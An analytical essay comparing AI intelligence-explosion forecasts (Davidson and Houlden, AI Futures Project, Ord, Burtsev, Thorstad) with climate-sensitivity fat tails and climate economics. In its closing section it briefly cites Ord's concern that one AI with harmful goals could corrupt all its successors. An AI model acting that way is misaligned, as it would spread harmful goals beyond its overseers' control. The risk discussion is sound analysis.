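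The last curve shows that log-uniform inputs can make a tail look like a power law when it isn't one. Between three and ten years, its average slope corresponds to an index of 1.06, so it looks more like a power law with index 1 than a thin tail. But its local slope rises from 0.6 at three years to 2.1 at ten, and the curve stops at 16 years because no sampled speed-up exceeds 32. A log-uniform range gives each doubling of the input equal probability, which produces a long, slow decline and then a sudden end. Three of the simulation's four inputs are log-uniform, a shape chosen for convenience rather than based on data.

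The simulation cannot follow the power law much beyond ten years of progress. Only 10% of runs have more than 15 years of progress available before they reach the ceiling, so the chance of 15 years of progress must be below the 12% that the power law predicts. The chance of more than 16 years is zero. The ceiling already rules out ten years of progress in 40% of runs. About three in ten of the other runs achieve ten years of progress in a single year.

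The results also can't be compared directly with climate sensitivity, because they are measured in years of progress, which count doublings in the level of software. A true tail index of 1 on that scale would imply that the level itself has a tail fatter than any power law.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they underestimate the tails in both directions. Their model extrapolates smooth trends, so it leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI discovers a radically better approach, or that the current approach stops working soon after full automation. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as today and might be more than 10 times as fast, but that 30 times would require a major paradigm change. The simulation provides no evidence for the 30-times limit, because its inputs already exclude anything faster.

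### Where the ceiling comes from

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling in two stages, with human learning as the reference point. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ calculations over 30 years of learning. They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10²⁸ calculations, which would make the training 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Allowing for errors in both figures, they put the gap at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

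They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than in humans.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
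| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low ends multiply to about 10⁴ and the high ends to 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden considered 10¹⁴ extremely high and suspected some double counting, so they lowered it to 10¹⁰. Adding the two stages gives 6 to 16 powers of ten. Effective computing power, which combines hardware and software gains, has grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each power of ten as a year of progress. Their judgement that 10¹⁴ was too high therefore shortened the tail from 20 years to 16. Their caution is reasonable, since the largest gain in training efficiency they cite for language models is about a hundredfold.

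When they presented the paper online, one critic objected that the model was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs justified. The critic asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times, and not 300 or 3 million, when known physical limits hardly constrain the answer, and worried that the formal presentation would make readers think the forecast was well supported by evidence. Davidson replied that the simulation made assumptions visible and let others change them. But he agreed that the uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the range they had used, and that a wider range would put more probability on dramatic outcomes.

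Another reader pointed out that the high ends multiplied to more than the paper stated, so Davidson reran the simulation with the top of the range six orders of magnitude higher. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. But the chance of ten years rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of 15 years in four months went from roughly zero to roughly 10%. The criticism therefore undermines the far-tail estimates much more than the headline result of three years in one, which depends mostly on the initial speed-up.

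How r falls on the way to the ceiling may matter even more than where the ceiling is. The simulation lowers r by the same amount with every doubling, an assumption that Davidson and Houlden say could easily be very wrong in either direction. With the other inputs at their middle values, ten years of progress would take about 10 months if r stayed at 1.2 until software was within a year of progress of the ceiling, but more than a million years if r declined steadily. The random draws never vary this assumption, so the published probabilities don't reflect the uncertainty about it.

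### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how long AI will take to pass a series of milestones, instead of how much progress fits into a year. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) did this for AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need with no help from AI and no increase in computing power for training, and then how much AI would speed them up.

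| Step | Human researchers alone (median) | Speed-up at the start | Speed-up at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 5 times | 25 times |
| To an AI vastly better than the best researchers | 19 years | 25 times | 250 times |
| To an AI vastly better than people at every mental task (superintelligence) | 95 years | 250 times | 2,000 times |

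Each step is about five times as hard as the last, but the initial speed-up is 5 times larger for the second step than for the first, and 10 times larger for the third than for the second. At those initial speeds, the three steps would take about 10, 9 and 5 months. The forecast times are shorter because the speed-up keeps growing during each step.

If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, about 13 months later. The 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the fast end is about 10 months before the median and the slow end is more than 70 years after it. The time to blow-up in the uncapped equation is also skewed toward long waits. The extreme slow end is partly due to the inputs, since the 80% range for how long the last step would take human researchers alone is 2.4 years to a million years.

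The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The new model includes growth in computing power and separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. With Eli Lifland's inputs, it gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

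Research taste drives the fastest takeoffs. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because experiments still need scarce computing power. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) omits this phase from its model, but notes that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. Taste alone can sustain an acceleration only if it improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, which is the same comparison that r describes.

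The AI Futures Project measures this contest by the ratio of each doubling time of AI's research speed-up to the previous one. In Davidson and Houlden's model, that ratio is 2^(1/r − 1). It doesn't depend on p, because p affects both how many software doublings are needed and how much each one shortens the next, and the two effects cancel. All three forecasts can therefore be put on one scale.

| Forecast | Median length of each doubling relative to the last | Equivalent r |
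|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| AI Futures Model, research taste alone | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The AI Futures Project moved its median from well above the critical value to below it in eight months, mostly because of a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. It based that estimate on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027. The 17% rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, because inputs that make AI good at research early also tend to make takeoff fast.

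A model with a lower median r can still give a higher chance of a very fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that AI 2027's median takeoff amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months, and their simulation gives about a 20% chance of a faster one. The AI Futures Model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as that median, even though its typical feedback is weaker. Growing computing power and the choice of endpoint each explain part of the difference. The AI Futures Project finds that most runs reach superintelligence before the limits of intelligence slow them much. In many of Davidson and Houlden's runs, ten years of progress is close to or beyond the limit.

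In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began simulating the training runs needed to turn better software into a better model, which lowered the chance of very fast takeoffs. Davidson and Houlden had found almost no such effect in their retraining variant, but they assumed that training can always shorten to keep pace. Lifland also raised two estimates of research taste after seeing early test results, which raises the chance of very fast takeoffs.

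One of the group's forecasters then adjusted both ends of the distribution by hand. The forecaster set a minimum length of six months for a quarter of the simulated takeoffs, to allow for unknown bottlenecks. To allow for AI's effect on chip production, the forecaster also set a maximum of two, five or ten years for three quarters of them, a quarter at each limit. These rules remove a quarter of all takeoffs shorter than six months and three quarters of those longer than ten years. The forecaster chose the limits by judgement, so that judgement directly determines much of the adjusted probability of very fast and very slow takeoffs.

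## How soon would each tail arrive, and what would cut it off?

Each pass through a feedback loop takes time, which neither the gain formula nor the growth equation for AI software takes into account. In the climate, most of the delay comes from the ocean. In AI research, it comes from designing, training and deploying each new model. These delays limit how extreme the outcome can be by a given date.

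### The ocean as a temporary brake

The deep ocean is cold and takes centuries to warm. Until it does, it draws heat from the surface, which stays cooler than it will eventually be. Two years after the paper on why climate sensitivity is so unpredictable, Baker and Roe modeled this effect in a paper subtitled *Why Is Climate Change So Predictable?* (2009). Their model has a well-mixed upper ocean that exchanges heat with the air and slowly passes some of it down to the deep water. More heat flows down as the surface warms, so ocean heat uptake acts as a negative feedback that fades as the deep water warms.

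By the IPCC's central estimates, doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 3°C of warming, which corresponds to an f of 0.6. If carbon dioxide rises gradually, though, the warming is only 1.8°C by the time it has doubled, as if f were 0.33. The ocean therefore temporarily subtracts roughly 0.27 from f. In Roe and Baker's worked example, an f two standard deviations above the mean is 0.91, which eventually gives 13.3°C of warming. Subtracting 0.27 leaves 0.64, which gives 3.3°C. For an f two standard deviations below the mean, the same subtraction lowers the warming only from 2.0 to 1.4°C. Even an f of 1 gives 4.4°C by the time carbon dioxide has doubled.

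The same uncertainty about feedbacks therefore produces a much narrower range of warming for this century than for the distant future. *Knowability and no ability in climate projections* (Roe, 2010) quotes the IPCC's then-current judgement that the warming when CO2 doubles had at least a 9 in 10 chance of exceeding 1°C and less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 3°C.

### Why the hottest outcomes take longest

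Roe and Bauman (2012), in *Climate sensitivity*, asked how long the far tail would take to develop. They used an earlier result by James Hansen and colleagues that a climate's adjustment time grows as the square of its sensitivity.

The adjustment time grows as the square of the sensitivity because of how heat spreads downwards. The time is proportional to the sensitivity multiplied by the amount of water that has to warm. Diffusing heat reaches a depth that grows as the square root of time, so the longer the adjustment takes, the more water has to warm. The time is therefore proportional to the sensitivity multiplied by the square root of the time. Dividing both by that square root shows that the square root of the time is proportional to the sensitivity, so the time is proportional to the sensitivity squared.

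If a climate with a sensitivity of 1.5°C takes 50 years to complete 63% of its warming, one with a sensitivity of 15°C takes 5,000 years. The table gives the values in between. Its last column uses the standard equation for heat diffusing into a very deep ocean, scaled to the same 50 years.

| Climate sensitivity | Feedback factor | Time to 63% of the warming | Warming 100 years after a sudden doubling |
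|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.20 | 50 years | 1.1°C |
| 3°C | 0.60 | 200 years | 1.6°C |
| 4.5°C | 0.73 | 450 years | 1.9°C |
| 8°C | 0.85 | 1,400 years | 2.3°C |
| 15°C | 0.92 | 5,000 years | 2.6°C |
| Infinite | 1 | Never | 3.0°C |

After a century, a planet exactly at the critical value is less than half a degree warmer than one with a sensitivity of 15°C. Warming on the planet at the critical value grows only as the square root of time, so it takes 400 years to reach 6°C and 1,600 years to reach 12°C.

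Roe and Bauman used the fuller 2009 model, with the same bell curve for f as in Roe and Baker's worked example. Three standard deviations above the mean, f is 1.04 and the climate is formally unstable, but warming still takes about 250 years to reach 6°C after a sudden doubling of CO2. The median path stays below 3°C for the first thousand years. The distribution of warming starts as a bell curve and becomes lopsided only gradually. Its skewness, which is zero for a symmetric curve, is 0.79 after 50 years, 1.29 after 200 and 1.91 after 1,000.

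They conclude that, strictly speaking, the warming has no fat tail at any finite date, because infinite temperature takes infinite time. That reason alone isn't quite enough, since a quantity that is always finite can still have a fat tail. But they also exclude values of f above 1.04, so the warming has a definite maximum on every date. The energy arriving from the sun would also set a maximum, though an extremely high one.

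Very high temperatures could still arrive this century if emissions are large enough. In Roe and Bauman's scenario with no climate policy, the added heat reaches about 8 watts per square metre by 2100, twice the effect of doubling CO2. The median warming is 4°C, the range within three standard deviations is about 3 to 8°C, and the distribution is not especially skewed. The danger in 2100 comes mainly from the amount of added heat, and the tail of climate sensitivity adds little.

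The long delay also leaves time for other processes to limit the warming. A single doubling of carbon dioxide would lead to 13°C of warming only if the concentration stayed doubled for thousands of years. Roe notes that the ocean eventually absorbs much of what people emit, though 25 to 40% remains in the air for hundreds of thousands of years. This absorption would lower the extreme outcomes but not eliminate them.

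People can also change course. Roe describes simulations by Allen and Frame in which governments aim to hold carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million, which on the best estimate leads to 2°C of warming. The possible warming by 2150 covers a wide range if governments keep to that target, but comes much closer to 2°C if they recalculate it in 2050 from the warming observed by then. The high-sensitivity paths are still far from their final temperatures in 2150, so a correction in 2050 comes early in their warming.

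### Fixed and shrinking rounds of AI improvement

The AI growth equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps with the next. Ord argues that improvement comes in rounds, since an AI system has to design, build and deploy a better one before that one can contribute. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also comes in rounds. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps too short to notice. In AI research, a round can last months or years.

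The generation time is the length of a round. If it stays constant, growth cannot reach infinity by any date, however much each round achieves, because only a finite number of rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. If rounds keep getting shorter, infinitely many may fit into a finite time, as they do in Solomonoff's model, where each round takes half as long as the last. Growth can then reach infinity even if each round brings only a small improvement.

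The table compares two invented systems that both start at level 2. In one, every round takes a year and squares the level. In the other, the first round takes a year, each later round takes half as long as the one before, and every round adds 1 to the level.

| Time | Fixed rounds, level squared each time | Halving rounds, 1 added each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 3 |
| 1.5 years | 4 | 4 |
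| 1.75 years | 4 | 5 |
| 2 years | 16 | Infinite |
| 3 years | 256 | – |
| 5 years | 4.3 billion | – |

By Ord's general theorem, growth reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the level rises without limit and the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total. Even if the rounds shrink towards zero, their total length can be infinite. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the system completes over 12,000 rounds in the first ten years, and by then each takes about 40 minutes. But the total length is still infinite, so growth never reaches infinity at a finite date.

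Shrinking doubling times alone therefore do not produce a blow-up. In the fixed-round example, the level doubles 16 times during the fifth year, or about once every 23 days on average. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, while the generation time stays at one year and the level stays finite.

The theorem is about whether a system reaches infinity in finite time, which is a poor guide to what matters in practice. One second before it blows up, the halving system in the table has reached only level 27. The fixed-round system never blows up, but it passes level 4 billion in five years, so a planner would have far more reason to worry about it.

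### A floor on the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops can already take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions. But that software is only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and the gains soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Better methods of training a model from scratch take months to put into use, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

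Suppose each round doubles the quality of software, the first round takes six months, and every later round is 10% shorter than the one before. If rounds can keep getting shorter without limit, the equation gives infinite quality after 60 months. If no round can take less than a month, rounds reach that minimum after about 50 months and 17 doublings. Quality then doubles once a month, so after 60 months it has doubled 27 times.

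Ord thinks growth in a real takeoff might start at the steady rate that human researchers achieve, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, and settle at a much faster steady rate when the rounds can't get any shorter. Later it would level off as software approaches its ceiling. The growth equation could fit the accelerating phase well and then fail. Ord adds in a footnote that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, also thought growth towards a true infinity was unlikely.

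Adding rounds to the earlier growth equation shows how much a floor matters. The table uses Davidson and Houlden's central values, with r at 1.2, p at 0.3 and software initially doubling every 11 days. The AI doing the research improves only at the end of each round, while ideas get harder to find throughout. The calculation assumes no ceiling on software.

| Time since full automation | Doublings with no delay | With one-month rounds | With three-month rounds |
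|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 months | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| 9 months | 51 | 27 | 17 |
| 12 months | Past blow-up | 42 | 24 |

With three-month rounds, growth no longer becomes infinite, and much of the first-year acceleration disappears. Software doubles 24 times that year, compared with 32 if growth stayed at its initial pace. But the number of doublings rises each round, from 5.0 to 5.6, 6.4 and 7.2, so growth is still faster than exponential.

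Delay also removes the strict fat tail from the level of AI on a given date, as it does for the temperature. With r no higher than 3.6 and rounds of fixed length, the level has a finite maximum, but it can be too high to be of much practical use. At r = 3.6, three-month rounds would allow about 210 doublings in the first year, far beyond the highest ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. For moderate values of r, the generation time is the main limit on progress in the first year, but for the highest values software would hit its ceiling first.

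### How fast an acceleration can build

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats the delay as continuous. In this model, the rate of progress depends on how capable AI was one delay ago, because newer improvements have not yet reached the systems that do the research. Progress also gets harder as capability rises. Burtsev defines R as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder, and the critical value of R is 1.

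Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen. If capability is measured in doublings of software, the feedback strength is p and the rate of hardening is β, so R is p/β, which is the returns to research, r. The delay changes how quickly growth accelerates, but not the critical value.

A lucky discovery might put AI research slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That lead shrinks over time if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. The table shows how long the lead takes to double when p is 0.3 and improvements take half a year to feed back into research, the delay that Burtsev uses.

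| R | Software doubling every 3 months | Progress 8 times as fast | Fastest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 25 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| 1.2 | 7 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 9 months | 6 months |

The last column follows from a limit that Burtsev derives. When research is extremely fast, each generation of AI quickly uses up the improvements within its reach and then has to wait for its successor. The lead therefore grows by at most a factor of R per delay, which is a continuous growth rate of ln(R)/delay. Only a higher R or a shorter delay can raise this limit, not more researchers or money.

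Research may never get fast enough to reach this limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. To add useful work, extra researchers need methods for dividing up research and combining the results. If those methods improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, much of the extra labour is wasted.

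### When discoveries run short

The acceleration can also end because there is less left to discover. In Burtsev's model, each approach to AI has a frontier it can't pass, and research gets harder without limit as capability nears that frontier. Unless the feedback also grows without limit, R must fall below 1 before capability reaches it.

Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback on a capability scale that runs from 0 (today) to 1 (the frontier). Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a specified set of tasks, is at 0.5, and superintelligence is at 0.8. The share of AI's potential help that remains after testing and deployment starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as capability grows, so R can rise before it falls.

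| Peak value of R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence | Capability at which R falls back to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 | – |
| 0.2 | 21 | 53 | Never above 1 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 2.1 | 8 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.87 |

These are illustrations, and Burtsev says they are not forecasts. The 24 years come from expert surveys, while the positions of AGI and superintelligence and the strength of the feedback are assumptions. The comparison between rows is more informative than the dates. Even feedback that never reaches the critical value makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier. In the third row, R is above 1 only between capabilities of 0.11 and 0.30, so the self-sustaining acceleration ends well before AGI. Superintelligence still arrives 71 years earlier than without feedback, because the lead gained during the acceleration remains.

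In the last row, R is still about 1.5 when AI reaches superintelligence, so the frontier is too far away for a shortage of discoveries to prevent a fast takeoff. A new architecture or training method may also move the frontier by opening up further discoveries, pushing R above 1 again and producing several bursts of acceleration with slower periods between them.

In Burtsev's version, a shortage of computing power limits which systems companies can deploy but doesn't change R. If infrastructure supports only twice the computing power needed for AGI when AGI arrives, the shortage begins between AGI and superintelligence and lengthens that interval. With eight times the power needed, infrastructure supports more than the software requires throughout.

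Slowing one laboratory may not be enough to end the acceleration. Burtsev also simulates three groups that each have an R below 1 but learn much from one another. Together they pass the critical value, because an advance by one group speeds up the others and some of the benefit returns to it. In this simulation, the first superintelligence arrives 2.8 years after the first AGI. With three more secretive laboratories making 25% more effort, the gap is 6.1 years.

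### Why early evidence settles so little

At first, a system just above the critical value behaves much like one just below it. With software doubling every three months and a half-year delay, a small lead grows by about 6% over two years if R is 1.05 and shrinks by about 6% if R is 0.95. Nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to see the difference. In the climate, a feedback factor of 0.92 leads to 2.6°C of warming after a century, and a factor of 1 leads to 3.0°C.

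Carbon dioxide traps heat at a limited rate, and the planet must accumulate more heat to reach balance when climate feedbacks are strong. The most extreme final temperatures therefore take longest to reach. Stronger feedback has the opposite effect in AI research, where it increases the supply of research itself and so brings any given level of software sooner. So a slow start is reassuring about the next century of warming even if sensitivity is high. In AI research, it is reassuring only if R stays close to 1, and R can rise as AI takes over more of the work.

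The cooling from pollution particles is so uncertain that the warming so far fits either a weak push on a sensitive climate or a stronger push on a less sensitive one. Roe and Bauman point out that economic models that leave out this link between push and sensitivity combine a high sensitivity with too strong a push, so their hottest projections warm too soon.

The ambiguity would matter even if all human influence on the climate stopped at once. The particles would wash out of the air within weeks, but much of the carbon dioxide would remain. According to Roe, the 90% range for the eventual warming would then be 0.3 to 6°C, almost entirely because nobody knows how much warming the particles have been offsetting. He expects us to learn more over several decades as the climate responds, first about the warming at doubling and only later about the eventual warming.

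Fast AI progress is similarly ambiguous. It may come from strong feedback, or from rapid growth in staff and computing power with weak feedback. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that R exceeds 1.

Ord points out that even perfect data about today's research wouldn't show whether growth reaches infinity, because that depends on the returns at every future level of AI, and these may be stronger or weaker than today's. He still counts strong returns today as some evidence for an explosion, but today's returns can't confirm one or rule it out unless we already know how they will change. If climate feedbacks were constant, we could calculate the final warming from sufficiently accurate measurements of f today. If they change with temperature, climate forecasts have the same problem as AI forecasts, though past warm periods offer a partial check.

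Ord suggests tracking the generation time as well as the returns, and possibly requiring leading laboratories to report how long they take to train a new model from scratch and to improve it afterwards with reinforcement learning. People could use these figures to judge how fast an acceleration could build and how many rounds of evidence to expect, but not whether the acceleration would continue. In the delay calculation with R at 2 and progress 8 times as fast, the lead doubles in nine months, before a second six-month development cycle has finished.

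## Should the two tails count equally when the risks are compared?

A long tail matters for policy only if its outcomes would be harmful and people can do something about them. Economists examined both conditions for climate change soon after Roe and Baker's paper, and their arguments may also apply to AI.

### How the feedback tail entered climate economics

To value a climate policy, economists often calculate an expected loss by multiplying the damage at each possible level of warming by the probability of that warming and adding the results. Weitzman pointed out that the gain formula can make this sum infinite. If damage grows with the square of the warming, the expected loss depends on the average squared warming. His assumptions give a tail index of 2, which makes that average infinite.

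But the most extreme warming takes an extremely long time to arrive, and economists usually give later losses less weight. Weitzman therefore treated the discount rate, which sets how quickly the weight given to losses shrinks over time, as uncertain too, with a small chance that the right rate is close to zero. He concluded that the expected loss was still infinite. He called this result a "dismal proposition" but admitted that he had reverse-engineered the model to produce it.

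The proof is mistaken because it shows only that one expression becomes infinite at the point where f reaches 1 and the discount rate reaches zero. The average over all values can still be finite. Under Weitzman's own assumptions, the expected loss at a distant time t grows only as the logarithm of t, while its average weight shrinks as 1/t², so the total is finite. The conclusion holds for Roe and Baker's bell curve, cut off at f = 1. The expected loss then grows in proportion to t and the weighted loss shrinks only as 1/t, so the total is infinite. Whether the expected loss is infinite therefore depends on the density of f just below 1, which measurements can't determine.

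Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that capping f or the warming removes it but leaves a large number that depends on an arbitrary choice of cap. The table checks this for the bell curve in Roe and Baker's worked example, assuming that damage grows as the square of the eventual warming and isn't discounted.

| Highest f allowed | Highest warming | Expected loss, as a multiple of the loss at the median warming |
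|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 8°C | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 12°C | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 24°C | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 120°C | 3.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,200°C | 13 |

Raising the cap from 0.99 to 0.999 quadruples the expected loss, and both caps allow temperatures at which the formula is meaningless. But the bell curve that matches the 2020 climate assessment gives an expected loss of about 1.2 for every cap in the table. Better evidence about f has largely solved Weitzman's problem, provided damage grows no faster than the square of the warming.

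In *Tall tales and fat tails*, Calel, Stainforth and Dietz (2013) examined that condition and the speed at which the climate warms. They used DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, to value a policy that keeps carbon dioxide below 500 parts per million. In every version, the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C was 25%, and only the shape of the distribution beyond that point changed. They ran the model 400 years ahead for 100,000 values of the sensitivity. The table gives the permanent rise in consumption that would be worth as much as the policy.

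| Tail above 4.5°C | Nordhaus's damages | Steeper damages | Steeper damages, faster warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal (thinnest) | 0.31% | 0.47% | 0.80% |
| Fitted to climateprediction.net | 0.34% | 0.75% | 1,996% |
| Roe and Baker (fattest) | 0.35% | 76.7% | 438,800% |

In Nordhaus's version, even 10°C of warming costs 17% of the world's output. No run ends in catastrophe within 400 years, so the shape of the tail hardly matters. The steeper damages are similar to Nordhaus's for small warmings but can drive consumption close to zero. Avoiding that has enormous value in DICE, so the few hottest runs determine the result. For the last column, Calel and colleagues lowered the energy needed to warm the surface by one degree from the high end of the observed range to near its middle. Warming then becomes catastrophic within the 400 years at lower sensitivities than before.

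No policy could be worth 4,388 times everything people consume, so the last figure is a sign that the calculation has broken down. A fat tail in f dominates the economics only if extreme warming would be catastrophic and come soon enough to matter. Neither condition can be established from the gain formula.

### Applying one standard to both

Someone who supports paying to guard against a climate feedback factor of 0.8, when the best estimate is 0.6, accepts that an unlikely outcome can justify insurance and that scientists' inability to rule it out is a reason to act. That person can't consistently dismiss a fast AI takeoff merely because nobody knows r, the returns to research. Weitzman described global warming as one example of a feedback process with a fat tail, and argued that anyone who wants to ignore an improbable tail must first show that its probability multiplied by the harm is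 small.

Even a strong sceptic about the AI models is left with a risk worth guarding against. Davidson and Houlden's range implies a 58% chance that r is above 1. Suppose a sceptic gives their growth model only a 10% chance of being roughly right, and assumes that progress won't accelerate if it is wrong. The chance of acceleration is then still about 6%, close to the current estimate of a 7% chance that climate sensitivity is between 4.5 and 8°C. To bring it down to 0.4%, the chance of f reaching 1 in the 2007 climate example, the sceptic would have to give the growth model less than a 1% chance of being roughly right.

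Reducing uncertainty would also affect the two cases differently. Better measurements of f can rule out most of the extreme outcomes, because the best estimate of f is well below 1. The central estimate of r is so close to 1 that narrowing the range around it would hardly change the chance of acceleration. Uncertainty about r is therefore not a reason to think acceleration is unlikely. A sceptic needs reasons to think that the central estimate is too high or that the growth equation is wrong.

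The best reply to the consistency argument is that the principle is right but the evidence for the two tails differs. The climate formula comes from the conservation of energy, and the ice ages show that f was well below 1, whereas the AI formula comes from economics. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, takes the possibility of an explosion seriously. But it warns that economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the historical estimates of r could be biased in either direction.

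The 58% therefore rests on much weaker evidence than the 7%, and the two should not have equal weight in a decision. But weak evidence for a model isn't evidence that progress will be slow, since progress could also be faster than a wrong model predicts. To justify ignoring the risk, a sceptic needs evidence against acceleration comparable to the evidence the ice ages provide against a high f.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

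The philosopher David Thorstad offers several such reasons in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), which criticises the claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. One of his examples is a 1960 model of world population, which fitted past growth to a curve that reached infinity on November 13, 2026. That date has passed, and the population did not grow as the model predicted.

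Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever is working on them.

The growth equation already includes this effect, as Thorstad acknowledges, and harder ideas alone don't prevent acceleration. His own example of computer chips shows why. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, so keeping up the pace took eighteen times as much research. That is about four doublings of effort. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which gives an r of about 5. (For software, r is much closer to 1.)

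Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Computing power for experiments may be such a bottleneck. But a limit of ten isn't very reassuring. Ord, who also doubts that growth will head towards infinity, argues that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because it would squeeze a decade of progress into each year.

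Thorstad also mentions physical limits, but Davidson and Houlden's simulation includes a ceiling and still gives a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year.

His last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks, performance rose only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, which answers this objection for chess and Go but not for weather forecasts. The growth equation counts copies of an AI researcher, which partly avoids the problem, though Tadepalli doubts that more copies can replace better ones.

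Thorstad's arguments work better against growth to godlike intelligence than against several years of progress compressed into one. The second claim needs less evidence, but the published evidence for it is fragile too. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. Their average for λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This makes no allowance for duplicated work or a shortage of chips. If λ is replaced with Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3 and r stays at about 1.4, the tenfold increase would take about six years, which would give governments a far better chance to respond. Neither calculation includes an initial jump when AI takes over the research.

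Thorstad concludes that some well-known estimates of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) lack a firm scientific basis. Ord put the risk from AI at 10% by 2100, and the philosopher William MacAskill put it at 3%. Thorstad limits the conclusion to estimates that rely on an intelligence explosion, so it doesn't cover harms AI could cause more slowly.

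### From speed to harm

Warming does harm directly. Calel and colleagues cite a calculation by Sherwood and Huber that with about 12°C of global warming, most people would be living in places where, for extended periods, heat and humidity would prevent the human body from cooling itself. Economists disagree about the cost of less extreme warming, but they agree that more heat causes more damage.

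Better AI software does no harm by itself, and faster progress has large benefits. Chan and colleagues expect it could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. He nevertheless argues for slower progress, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

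Ord gives four reasons why faster self-improvement could be dangerous:

- It would probably speed up the creation of risks more than safety research, decisions within companies or society's response.
- One AI with harmful goals could corrupt all of its successors.
- Larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.
- A company a few months ahead would have a much larger lead in capability, which makes it more likely that one winner takes everything.

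Only some kinds of protection can speed up along with AI. Chan and colleagues expect that cyber attacks and defences could both move at machine speed. Defence is harder in biology. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject the vaccine. They also worry that courts, legislatures and rival states couldn't restrain a powerful actor that can vastly outthink them.

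If AI progress becomes ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast, ten years' worth of AI progress will take one year and come with only five years' worth of safety research. A legislature that works at its usual speed will have only that one year, even if safety research keeps up fully.

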